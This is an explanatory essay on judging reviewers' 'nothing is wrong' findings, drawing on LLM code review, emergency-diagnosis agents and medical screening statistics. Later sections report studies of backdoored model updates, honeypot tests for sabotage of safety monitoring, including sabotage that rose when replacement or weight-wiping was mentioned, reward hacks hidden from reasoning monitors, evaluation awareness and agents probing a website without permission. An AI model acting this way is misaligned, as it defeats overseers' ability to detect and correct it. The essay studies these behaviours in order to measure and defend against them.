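| Verdict, then reason | Yes | 72.2% | 2.9% | 51.5% |
| Reason, then verdict | No | 81.4% | 8.8% | 28.1% |
| Reason, then verdict | Yes | 86.7% | 8.8% | 17.8% |

Putting the reason before the verdict helped even without the tracing instruction. Tracing helped only when the model did it before deciding. Tracing after the verdict roughly tripled the length of the answers but did not make them more accurate.

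Gemma became better at telling correct modules from buggy ones, while GPT-4.1 mini mostly became less likely to report a bug, a difference the averages don't show. Gemma's false alarms fell from 44 to 18 out of 114 correct modules, and it still missed four bugs. GPT-4.1 mini's false alarms fell from 61 to 21, but its misses rose from 3 to 16. On the bell-curve model of suspicion scores, the distance between correct and buggy modules grew from 2.1 to 2.8 standard deviations for Gemma, but only from 1.9 to 2.0 for GPT-4.1 mini.

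GPT-4.1 was in between, with 45 fewer false alarms and eight more misses. With equal numbers of correct and buggy modules, the change in GPT-4.1 mini's answers was an improvement only if a miss is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. If only 10% of modules were buggy, that limit would rise to about 28 times. A developer who makes this change should measure both types of error again before keeping it.

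Models that already reasoned at length before answering gained little. Claude Haiku 5.5 stayed at 97.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 96.9% to 98.2%. This fits the explanation that the order matters because it lets a model reason before it commits to an answer.

The result also bears on the dispute about knowledge. Only three of GPT-4.1 mini's 61 original false alarms had an explanation that contradicted the verdict. The rest looked like ignorance of Verilog or of the specification, yet most false alarms disappeared when the model had to give its reasons first. Some of them disappeared because the model became less likely to report bugs in general. But the model may also have known some of the rules and not used them, like the students who knew the symptoms of a heart attack and didn't ask about them.

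### Why voting didn't help

Another possible remedy is to ask the same model several times and take the majority verdict. Mahmud tried this with Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.4, collecting five answers per module with some randomness in the sampling. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. Voting can remove random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, and all five answers agreed on 93 to 94% of the modules. GPT-5.4's majority verdict was wrong on 38 modules, and on 28 of those the vote was unanimous.

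Voting across models did somewhat better than repeating one model. When Mahmud chose three models from different companies without looking at the modules used to score them, their majority vote reached 97.4%, which only matched the best single model. Disagreement between models was more useful. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 219 of the 228 modules and were right on 217 of those. An engineer could simulate the other nine. This method depends on two strong reviewers, and even these two both missed the same bug in one module.

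### Planted faults and lucky detections

Developers often test reviewers by planting faults in working code, such as by swapping one operator for another. Mahmud compared planted faults with real ones in the same 42 designs. Across all 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). The false alarm rates on the correct modules were similar, at 22% and 21%.

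Mahmud suggests that a planted fault changes one visible detail, whereas an AI-written bug sits in code generated to look right. A reviewer can notice a planted fault, such as a strange operator, without working out what the module does. If a developer uses planted faults to decide how long a reviewer should search, the search may therefore be too short to find real bugs.

A correct verdict doesn't prove that the reviewer found the bug, either. Mahmud examined the explanations for all 1,309 cases in which a model had flagged a buggy module. Two AI judges compared each explanation with the actual defect, and a third settled disagreements. The explanation identified the real defect in 94% of cases. The judges decided that 50 explanations described a defect that didn't exist, and a person who checked these confirmed 48. Most of the other explanations that missed the real defect were too vague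 to identify any defect.

These lucky detections happen partly because the models reject too many modules. A model that reports imaginary faults in most correct modules will also report them in buggy ones, where its verdict will be right by accident. GPT-4.1 gave a false reason for nine of its 112 detections. Llama flagged 84 buggy modules but identified the real defect in only 47.

One case resembles satisfaction of search, except that the first finding was false. The specification required a module's reset to be tied to the clock, but the designer had not done this, so the module reset at the wrong moment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module for using a legal SystemVerilog feature and never mentioned the reset. An engineer who followed their advice would have rewritten a harmless line and left the bug in place.

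### One negative blood test

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of emergency patients with chest pain, shows premature closure in the opposite direction, towards a false finding that nothing is wrong. The study turned 9,302 real hospital visits into an interactive test. An AI agent starts with the patient's history and the notes from arrival. It then requests examinations, blood tests or scans one at a time, each at a stated price, and decides when to give a diagnosis. It can take at most 20 steps. If the hospital never ran a test, the agent learns that no result is available.

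Wu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 400 of the visits. Another model graded their answers with a scoring guide that the researchers had adjusted to match a physician's ratings. The best of the ten was right about half the time. In 139 visits the patient had a condition that needed urgent treatment, such as a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism, and the models missed 24% to 45% of these.

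Agents repeatedly made mistakes with tests for troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. Its level can take hours to rise, so doctors often repeat the test. When agents failed to diagnose a heart attack, they had typically looked at about one of the three available results. They also treated a negative result as ruling out heart disease altogether. Some patients had unstable angina, in which the heart gets too little blood but its muscle may not yet be damaged, and the agents in effect told them that their hearts were not causing their symptoms.

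The same shortcut hid illnesses that troponin doesn't test for. After apparently excluding a heart attack, agents sometimes failed to order the CT scan that would have revealed an embolism or a torn aorta. Among patients with an embolism, agents were right in 84% of the attempts in which they ordered the scan and 44% of those in which they didn't. (The scan may not explain the whole difference, because agents probably ordered it more often when they already suspected an embolism.)

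Invented numbers show why the shortcut fails. Suppose a patient has a 12% chance of a heart attack, a 4% chance of an embolism and a 2% chance of a torn aorta. A troponin test detects 90% of heart attacks and, to keep the example simple, is never positive for anything else. After a negative result, the chances are

heart attack: 0.012 ÷ 0.892 = 1.3%

embolism: 0.04 ÷ 0.892 = 4.5%

torn aorta: 0.02 ÷ 0.892 = 2.2%.

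The 0.892 is the overall chance of a negative result. The negative result makes a heart attack much less likely and the other two conditions slightly more likely, but the patient still has an 8% chance of something dangerous.

One of the real patients was a 55-year-old man with three weeks of chest pain on exertion. Both troponin results were negative and his chest X-ray was clear. But a blood marker that rises when the body breaks down clots was four times the upper limit of normal, and a CT scan found clots in every lobe of his lungs.

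Ordering more tests does not by itself prevent premature closure. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, retrieved 75% of the available evidence and had the lowest average score, while Qwen3.8-27B retrieved 52% and had the highest. Some agents ran out of steps because they kept requesting a test that the hospital had never done. In 45% of the failed attempts, the model involved also failed when it received the whole record at once, so at least part of its problem was interpreting the evidence. These failures included many overdiagnoses as well as missed illnesses.

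Four emergency physicians in China did the same task and missed 34% of the urgent conditions, but they read translated records, worked in an unfamiliar system and covered only part of the set. The models were also smaller than the strongest ones available in late 2026, which may do better.

### A stopping procedure

These failures suggest a procedure of listing what would show a fault, looking for each item, and then deciding whether there is a fault. The table applies this procedure to the report of a crash on an empty list and shows how much each step has been tested.

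| Step | Example | Tested on AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List what would show a fault, starting with the most harmful | A crash on an empty list, or on a list that becomes empty after filtering | Partly. A list of flaw types helped DeepSeek find more rigged backtests with fewer false alarms, but people wrote the list |
| 2. Look for each item and record "found", "not found" or "couldn't check" | Run the function on both kinds of list | Partly. Telling agents to reproduce a reported bug did little by itself; the written record is untested |
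| 3. Finish the list even after finding a fault | If the first list causes a crash, still try the second | No |
| 4. Write the results before the verdict | State what happened in each run, then answer | Yes. This reduced false alarms in weaker models, but three of them missed more bugs |
| 5. Choose "fault", "nothing wrong" or "undetermined" | If the program won't run and reading it doesn't settle the question, answer "undetermined" | Partly. Permission to change nothing helped on fixed bugs but also left more broken code alone |

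The list has to come before the search, because a reviewer that already favours an answer may list only the checks that support it. Where possible, the list should also come from outside the reviewer, for example from past bugs in the same program or a specialist's list of faults that must not be missed. A model can add items, but it can't list a kind of fault it has no information about.

Each check must also be able to reveal the fault. An agent that reads "fixed empty-list crash" in the version history has learned only what another programmer believed, which may be why agents so often left half-fixed programs alone. The agent can test the repair itself by running the function on a list that becomes empty after filtering. A second agent that tries to disprove reported faults can't replace this step, because it has nothing to disprove when the first agent reports no fault.

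The reviewer can skip a check if neither result would change its answer, following the reasoning behind Pauker and Kassirer's testing thresholds. If it has run all the useful checks and the remaining chance of a fault is below the action threshold, it should return a null finding. If an item it couldn't check leaves the chance above that threshold, it should answer "undetermined", even if the other results are clean. So a negative troponin test would not have been enough reason to stop investigating the man with clots in his lungs.

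None of these studies tested the five steps together. A developer could test them on fixed, half-fixed and broken versions of the same programs, giving one group of agents the procedure and telling another only to be careful. Both groups should have the same time and tools. If the procedure works, the agents using it should leave more of the fixed programs alone and repair more of the others than the second group does.

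## Judging the quality of a null finding

The person who receives a null finding usually can't tell whether it is correct, or they wouldn't have needed a reviewer. They have to judge it mostly by whether the search could have found a fault if there had been one. A program that prints "nothing wrong" without opening the file is correct about every clean file, but it would print the same words about a faulty one.

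The two questions had completely different answers in one part of a November 2026 experiment. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) studied what a team should do when a supplier sends it an "update", a language model that the supplier has trained further. An update may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt includes a secret phrase. In this experiment, the backdoored models wrote code that sent its web requests to the wrong address. The reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, read a one-page, script-written summary of how the extra training had changed the model's weights (its internal numbers), and a short description of what the supplier was supposed to change. It never saw the updates run.

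Some of the updates were LoRA adapters, small add-ons that modify a model without replacing all its weights. The reviewer raised no alarm on any of the 48 clean adapters or any of the 48 backdoored ones. A team would therefore have learned nothing from its null findings on the clean adapters, even though they were all correct.

### The chance of a fault that remains

The chance that a fault remains after a null finding is 1 minus the negative predictive value, which works out as

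[base rate × (1 − sensitivity)] ÷ [base rate × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × specificity].

The top line counts the faulty cases that the search misses, and the bottom line counts everything it clears.

Bulut's reviewer did much better on updates that replaced all the weights. It flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, a specificity of 97.8%, but its sensitivity depended heavily on the kind of backdoor. Each row of the table is calculated as if 5% of updates contained the backdoor named in that row, and no other.

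| Backdoor | Found by the reviewer | Chance that it is there after a null finding |
|---|---|---|
| Requests go to an address ending in ".invalid" | 40 of 47 | 0.8% |
| Requests go to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 | 1.7% |
| The code makes an extra request | 6 of 15 | 3.1% |
| One character of the address changes | 0 of 12 | 5.1% |
| ".invalid" again, but in a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 | 5.0% |

The same "nothing wrong" from the same reviewer cuts the risk to less than a sixth in the first row and does nothing in the last two. (The figure of 5.1% is slightly above 5% because the reviewer had removed a few clean updates from the pile by mistake and none of the bad ones.)

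The base rate doesn't have to come from a large population. It can be a reasonable estimate for the case at hand, and the reviewer can revise it after each check. Take the report of a crash on an empty list. Suppose the agent has seen a fix in the version history and puts the chance that some form of the crash survives at 30%. It runs the function on an empty list, a test that would expose 80% of the surviving crashes and never raises a false alarm. The function works, and the chance falls to

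0.30 × 0.20 ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) = 7.9%.

Then it tries a list that becomes empty after filtering, which would expose three-quarters of the crashes that the first test missed. That works too, and the chance falls to 2.1%. Repeating the first test would have left it at 7.9%, because the test would have missed the same crashes again. The action threshold is 4.8%, so the first test alone would not have justified a null finding, even if the agent had repeated it a hundred times.

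These numbers are invented, and in practice the sensitivity is the hard one to get.

### When a test has turned up no errors

A test that turns up no errors, such as DeepSeek's perfect score on 48 clean backtests, doesn't prove an error rate of zero. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* gives a simple rule for such results. If no errors occur in n cases, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n.

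The "rule of three" follows from one line of algebra. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons when many were claiming to have had no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. It advises using the rule for more than 30 cases.

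Bulut also tried the backdoor reviewer on a larger model, and it flagged none of 27 clean updates. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 27, or about 11% (10.5% by the exact formula). That limit is optimistic because the 27 updates came from only three random starting points and so were not independent. Bulut calls the experiment a first check and gives no confidence limit for it. The main experiment had 7 false alarms in 320 clean updates, which puts the limit at 4.07%, so it supports a stronger claim than the larger-model test despite its false alarms.

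When a reviewer reports no fault, the miss rate matters more than the false-alarm rate. On the larger model, the reviewer found all nine backdoors, but that result is compatible with a miss rate as high as 28%. To show that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of some kind of fault, a developer would need to test it on about 300 faulty cases without a miss.

The limit is the highest rate that the test leaves plausible, and it is easy to misuse as an estimate of the rate. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical tests for very rare conditions, shows how much the choice of rate can matter. A test had produced no false positives in 13,000 uses, for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the false-positive rate is zero, everyone who tests positive has the condition. If it is 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% of them do. Putting the rule-of-three limit of 3 in 13,000 into the same formula gives 1.7%.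 All three rates fit the data.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using the upper limit to be "conservative" can backfire in this way when someone uses it in a further calculation, and that it is better to use whatever else is known about the likely rate. For a code reviewer, that could be its record on similar programs. The rule also doesn't mean that the next batch will contain at most three errors. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) correct this misreading in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. If the backdoor reviewer's false-alarm rate were 11%, another 27 clean updates would produce three false alarms on average, and five or more about one time in six.

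### Planting known faults

The most direct way to learn what a search can find is to put faults where it will look and count how many it reports. The developer first has to confirm that the faults are there. Bulut tested each trained model on 300 prompts and counted a backdoor only if it worked on at least 95% of the prompts containing the secret phrase and almost never on the others. One of the 48 main backdoors failed this check, so Bulut left it out of the results.

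Bulut also checked whether the reviewer was reacting to the fault or to something else, by deleting the rows of the summary page that showed the backdoor and asking for a new review. The reviewer then flagged none of the 47 updates, whereas it flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were missing. It had also described the change correctly in all 40 of its original detections. If it had been flagging these updates for imaginary reasons, it would probably have kept flagging them after the evidence was gone.

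The result covers only the kinds of fault that the developer planted. Bulut had designed the summary page around redirected web requests, so its good results on redirects are no surprise. Bulut also asked another AI model, Gemini 4 Argon, to invent faults without telling it how the review worked. The reviewer found 2 of the 16 harmful ones. Bulut considers that experiment too small to support a conclusion, but it gives no reason to extend the 85% sensitivity to backdoors in general. Planted faults can also be easier to spot than natural ones, as they were in the circuit designs.

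Faults of different strengths are more useful than faults of one strength because they show how strong a fault must be to be detected. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, borrows this idea from how laboratories check scales with known weights. The null finding here is "this model's behaviour has not changed since we last tested it". Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from the same unchanged model and, as expected, found no difference. To make the equivalent of known weights, Kaplan took two small models and gave copies of each some extra training in answering medical questions. Some copies learned only from good advice, some only from advice that was harmful in subtle ways, and the rest from mixtures of the two. Kaplan then asked each copy questions such as whether it would accept being shut down.

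One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, reasons before it answers, and its answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained only on good advice until 90% of the training advice was harmful. A test of the copy trained on three-quarters harmful advice would therefore have returned a null finding. But when Kaplan turned reasoning off and retested the same copies, their answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Measurements of the model's internal activations had shown the change all along. The null finding was correct only for answers given with reasoning on, so it would be wrong for any customer who turns reasoning off to save money. Nobody would have known about this gap in the test without the planted changes.

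A test can also overstate sensitivity if its mix of cases is unrealistic. In *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes*, a 2016 study from Bradford, England, Hardy, Flintham and colleagues gave 18 radiographers two sets of bone and joint X-rays each. One set had a high share of abnormal images, as is usual in academic tests, and the other matched the workload of a local hospital service. The radiographers did not know how the sets were assembled.

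| | Set rich in abnormal images | Set matching the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.1% | 78.5% |

Specificity was about the same on both. The confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from 0.4 to 16.8 percentage points, so the true difference could be tiny or about twice the measured one. If the measured difference is real, it affects how far a null finding can be trusted. With a specificity of 90% and a base rate of 10%, the chance that a null finding has missed an abnormality is 1.6% at a sensitivity of 87.1% and 2.6% at 78.5%.

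Hardy and colleagues attribute this to the high share of abnormal images, which may lead readers to expect one. But if readers had only become more suspicious, they should also have raised more false alarms, and they didn't noticeably do so. Perhaps the abnormal images in the academic sets were also more obvious. The distinction matters for AI reviewers because a model that judges each case in a fresh conversation has no access to the earlier ones, so a high share of faulty cases shouldn't affect it unless the prompt reveals that share. Faults that are too obvious would still make the model look better than it is.

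Showing a reviewer two cases at once can have a similar effect. In one of Bulut's earlier experiments, an AI model compared backdoored updates with clean ones and told them apart in all 17 pairs. When it judged updates one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored ones. A team that receives an update has nothing to compare it with, so only the second result is relevant to the null findings it would get.

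### Recording what the search covered

Sensitivity measured on planted faults applies only to the parts that the reviewer examines. Suppose a reviewer finds 90% of the faults in any file it reads but runs out of time after reading 60% of the files. If faults are spread evenly, its overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. With a base rate of 10% and no false alarms, a null finding leaves a 4.9% chance of a fault, compared with 1.1% if the reviewer had read everything. Someone who sees only the verdict can't tell which case applies, so the reviewer has to record what it examined, how, and what it left out.

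Bulut's summary page shows what such a record might contain. One of its two tables covers every layer of the model, but only the largest directions of change in each. In the examples Bulut checked, those directions held 15 to 19% of the change to one important part of a typical layer. The other table covers the last layer's main processing block in full, but only at 115 words and word fragments from six sample tasks. The page can't show the secret phrase, and even a careful reviewer could miss a backdoor that acts on a word outside the 115.

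For the LoRA adapters, the second table was empty because those adapters don't touch the block it describes. This was stated on the page, but the reviewer still raised no alarm on any of the 96. A better system would have treated the empty table as "couldn't check" and answered "undetermined". The reviewer did something similar in 20 reviews where Bulut supplied no page, putting the chance of a hidden problem at exactly 50 out of 100 every time.

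The method belongs in the record because the same reviewer can miss problems with one method and catch them with another. Bulut also gave GPT-6 Astra a different page, which listed the words that the update had made more likely when both it and the original model were run on the six sample tasks. With that page, GPT-6 Astra flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and 1 of the 48 clean ones. Without the method, "GPT-6 Astra reviewed this adapter and found nothing" could describe either a worthless search or a fairly good one.

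### Following up the cases that were cleared

Planted faults help predict how many real faults a search will miss, but counting the actual misses requires following up on the cases it cleared. Breast screening programs do this by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's final scheduled screening.

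*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet, reports a Swedish trial that used interval cancers as its main outcome. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system determined whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas.

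| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The rates correspond to roughly 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard-reading group, and a gap of that size could easily be luck. The trial's designers had decided beforehand to count AI as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out a 20% increase, and the upper limit of 18% just meets that standard. So the trial supports the claim that null findings are not much less reliable with AI, but it doesn't establish that they are more reliable.

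The significant rise in sensitivity is compatible with the null finding, because sensitivity depends on how many cancers screening finds as well as on the number of interval cancers, which count as misses. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Most of the improvement came from finding these extra cancers, and only a little from having fewer turn up later. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced after the two years, or never. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which is somewhat reassuring because the confined ones are more likely to be harmless.

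Interval cancers are an imperfect count of wrong null findings. A fast-growing tumour may not have existed on the day of the mammogram, and a slow-growing one that the readers missed may go undetected for more than two years. Comparing two randomly assigned groups reduces much of this problem, because both groups have the same proportion of fast and slow tumours, apart from chance differences.

Software teams check the faults that a reviewer reports, since those need fixing, but rarely follow up null findings. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion in accuracy estimates verification bias. Suppose a reviewer with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity examines 1,000 programs, 100 of them faulty. It reports problems in 150 programs, 60 of which are faulty, and clears 850, including 40 faulty ones that the team is unlikely to check.

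| What the team checks | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 150 reports | 100% | 0% |
| The reports and a random tenth of the null findings | 94% | 47% |
| The same, counting each sampled null finding ten times | 60% | 90% |

In the first row, the team knows only about faults that the reviewer found, so the reviewer seems never to miss any. Adding a random sample helps only if the team weights it correctly, because each of the 85 sampled null findings represents ten null findings. The sample has to be random because, if the team rechecks only programs that customers complained about, it will learn mainly about the faults that customers notice.

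A sample of 85 would contain only about four of the missed faults, so the reviewer's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. If the sample contained none, then by the rule of three there could still be up to about 30 faulty programs among the 850. That is a modest result for the work of examining 85 programs thoroughly, but checking another 85 reports would not reveal any misses.

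### A safety test that found no sabotage

AI companies publish null findings about their own models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Here the problem would be a tendency of the model, and the search is a set of situations in which that tendency would show.

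How much a null finding can rule out depends first on how many situations were tested. If a model never sabotages anything in 1,000 independent trials, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.3% on its rate of sabotage. At that limit, a company that gave the model a million similar tasks could still face up to about 3,000 acts of sabotage. If the trials are slight variations on a few scenarios, they are not independent, and the upper limit is higher.

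Planted faults can show whether the test could have caught a model that wanted to sabotage. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post about Google DeepMind's work on earlier Gemini models, describes "honeypot" tests that use real coding tasks from the company's own safety research. In one, the model reviews a series of code changes, including an upgrade to the system that monitors models for scheming. A model that wanted to avoid being monitored could find an excuse to undo the upgrade. To simulate such a model, the researchers added a hidden goal to the prompt, for example that language models should be granted legal personhood. The models could be prompted into sophisticated scheming, so they were capable of this kind of sabotage and the tests could elicit it. But a goal written into a prompt may produce cruder, more easily caught behaviour than one a model picked up in training.

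The post also describes simulated scenarios in which Gemini models misbehaved about 2 to 3% of the time, and some of that misbehavior depended on the wording. In a scenario where a budget spreadsheet recommended replacing the model, deleting one sentence about wiping its weights reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. A tester who left that sentence out would have come close to a null finding.

Monitoring can lose sensitivity without anyone noticing. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's report about a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. During the run, the share of reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly) that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The sensitivity of a monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned, and no others,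 would have fallen from 89% to 64%. Meanwhile, talk of hacking fell by 61% and signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, so anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was going away.

The most serious worry is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Suppose a model would sabotage monitoring in real use, but detects 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 100 of 1,000 trials then provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the upper limit on the sabotage rate rises from 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%, to 3 ÷ 100, or 3%. If the model detects every test, the trials can't set an upper limit.

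*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models examined, researchers could tell from internal activations, better than chance, whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded that Mythos had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. A LessWrong post about these figures, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, the behaviour changed. Without that information, a reader can't correct the null findings for that change.

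The effect doesn't always make a model look safer. The Google DeepMind post reports that Gemini usually behaved better when it recognised a test, but sometimes misbehaved because it took the scenario for a test of its ability to deceive. The effect may also be small in some tests. Kaplan found as much change on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, but does not rule out an influence. The honeypots use real code and ordinary tasks, which should make recognition harder. An older argument in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* avoids much of the problem because it relies on tests of ability instead of inclination. A model that can't get around oversight very likely can't scheme successfully, but this argument doesn't apply to a model that passes the ability tests.

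The quality of a null finding also depends on what the test covered. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on the scope of its loss-of-control assessment and the assumptions behind it, a fuller record of coverage than most code reviewers produce. Its null finding is about sabotage of monitoring. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a later outside test in which Argon agents, set an impossible task and told never to give up, probed a real organisation's website without permission. That doesn't contradict Google's result, which covers a different kind of misbehaviour under different instructions.

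Google's result is therefore reasonable evidence that Argon doesn't readily sabotage monitoring in situations like the ones tested. It is much weaker evidence that Argon isn't hiding such a tendency, and more trials of the same kind would not strengthen that evidence.

### A scoring sheet

The sheet below turns these checks into six questions that a team can ask about any null finding.

| Question | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
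|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What did the search cover? | The record lists what the reviewer examined and what it left out | The record lists only what it examined | No record |
| 2. Could the checks have shown the fault? | Each check has failed on a version known to be faulty | Some have | None has, or the reviewer only read somebody's description |
| 3. How many planted faults does this search find? | Somebody has measured it on this kind of fault, in realistic cases | Somebody has measured it on other faults or easier cases | Nobody has measured it |
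| 4. Is the remaining chance of a fault below the action threshold? | Yes, even with the lowest plausible sensitivity | Yes, with the best estimate | No, or nobody has worked it out |
| 5. Did the test conditions match real use? | Yes | They differed in known ways | Nobody knows |
| 6. Does anyone follow up null findings? | Yes, a random sample | Only when someone complains | No |

The team should not add up the points, because a perfect record of coverage can't make up for a method that never finds the fault, as the LoRA adapters showed. If any of the first four questions scores zero, the team should treat the answer as "undetermined", whatever the other scores. The last two questions affect how far to trust both this null finding and the reviewer's next one.

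The sheet below covers the crash on an empty list and continues the invented figures from earlier. The team also ran the agent's two tests on 20 half-fixed versions from the library's history, and the tests exposed the crash in 19 of them.

| Question | Evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | The agent tried an empty list and a list emptied by filtering. It noted that it had not tried a list that two processes change at once | 2 |
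| 2. Checks | The first test fails on the version from before the fix, and the second fails on a half-fixed version | 2 |
| 3. Planted faults | 19 of 20 found, all from real incomplete repairs | 2 |
| 4. Remaining chance | 2.1% with a sensitivity of 95%, but 8.5% with the lowest plausible sensitivity, 78%. The threshold is 4.8% | 1 |
| 5. Conditions | The agent used a newer version of Python than most customers have | 1 |
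| 6. Follow-up | The team looks again only if somebody reopens the report | 1 |

None of the first four scores is zero, so the null finding stands. Its main weakness is that 20 planted faults are too few to estimate the sensitivity precisely. If the two tests had exposed the crash in all of 26 half-fixed versions, the lowest plausible sensitivity would have been 89%. The chance that a fault remains would then have been at most 4.5%, and the fourth score would have been 2. Rerunning the tests on the customers' version of Python would take a few seconds and resolve the problem behind the fifth score.

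## Reporting that nothing is wrong

The scoring sheet depends on facts that often only the reviewer has, so the reviewer's report has to include them. A useful report gives the conclusion in plain words, what the reviewer checked, what it couldn't check, how sure it is, and what would reopen the question.

### One review written three ways

Suppose the coding agent has finished with the report of a crash on an empty list. It could send the maintainer a bare all-clear:

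> Looks fine. The crash is fixed.

It could list everything that might still be wrong:

> The function appears to handle empty lists, but there could be edge cases. It might be worth adding more validation. Lists that two processes change at once could in theory cause problems. Older versions of Python may behave differently. It might also be worth writing more tests.

Or it could report what it found:

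> The reported crash is gone, and I left the function unchanged. I ran it on an empty list and on a list emptied by filtering, and both worked. The same two tests expose the crash in 19 of 20 half-fixed versions. I did not try a list that two processes change at once, and I used a newer version of Python than most of your customers have. I estimate a 2% chance that some form of the crash remains, though it could be as high as 8.5%. If the crash appears in the current release, could you reopen this and attach the input that caused it? Maria will check the crash logs in 15 days.

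The bare version may be correct, but it gives the maintainer no evidence of a search.

The hedged version is probably the least useful of the three, although each of its sentences is defensible. It has no conclusion, and it gives the maintainer several jobs without any reason to think that one of them matters. Cloudflare's engineers had to dismiss many security findings written in this style. The hedged version also makes gaps in the search sound like minor faults, by using phrases like "this could cause problems" where "I did not test this" would show the maintainer where the evidence stops.

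The full version is longer, and a maintainer with fifty reviews to read may stop after the first sentence, so that sentence has to contain the conclusion. If the tests had not run, the agent should state there that it couldn't tell whether the crash was gone, and it should include in the report what it would need in order to tell.

When reviewers state how sure they are that nothing is wrong, they have to consider more than the test result. *Interpreting negative test results when assessing cancer risk in general practice* gives the example of a patient who coughs up blood for no known reason. Even after a clear chest X-ray, the risk of cancer is 3%, and the article recommends referring such patients immediately without waiting for the X-ray. A report that said only "The X-ray is clear" would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell the patient that they still need a referral.

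### Safety-netting

The last two sentences of the full version are a form of safety-netting. *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to Roger Neighbour, who in 1987 gave family doctors (GPs) three questions to ask themselves about a provisional diagnosis: what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then.

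*Safety netting advice for respiratory tract infections in out-of-hours primary care* divides the advice given to patients into four parts: the alarm symptoms, the uncertainty, the expected time course, and how and where to get help. A GP might tell a parent that a child's fever is probably viral but that it is too early to be certain, that it should pass within a few days, and that the child should go to hospital at once if certain kinds of rash appear. Friedemann Smith and colleagues found that demonstrating a sign, such as pressing a glass against a rash to check for meningitis, made it clearer to parents than a description alone. They also recommend explicitly inviting patients to return with the same symptoms, because some fear the doctor will think they are wasting time.

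Safety-netting advice is often vaguer in practice. *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations* (Edwards, Ridd and colleagues, 2019) analysed recordings of 318 consultations in the west of England and found that GPs gave safety-netting advice in 64.5% of them. Just over half of the 390 pieces of advice were generic, such as "Any problems, then you know where we are," and 78% gave no timescale. GPs recorded the advice in the medical notes for only 45% of the problems it applied to.

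GPs were also much more likely to give the advice about the first problem they assessed than about later ones. A model that rules out several suspected faults in one review could show the same pattern, so each finding of no fault needs its own statement of what would reopen it.

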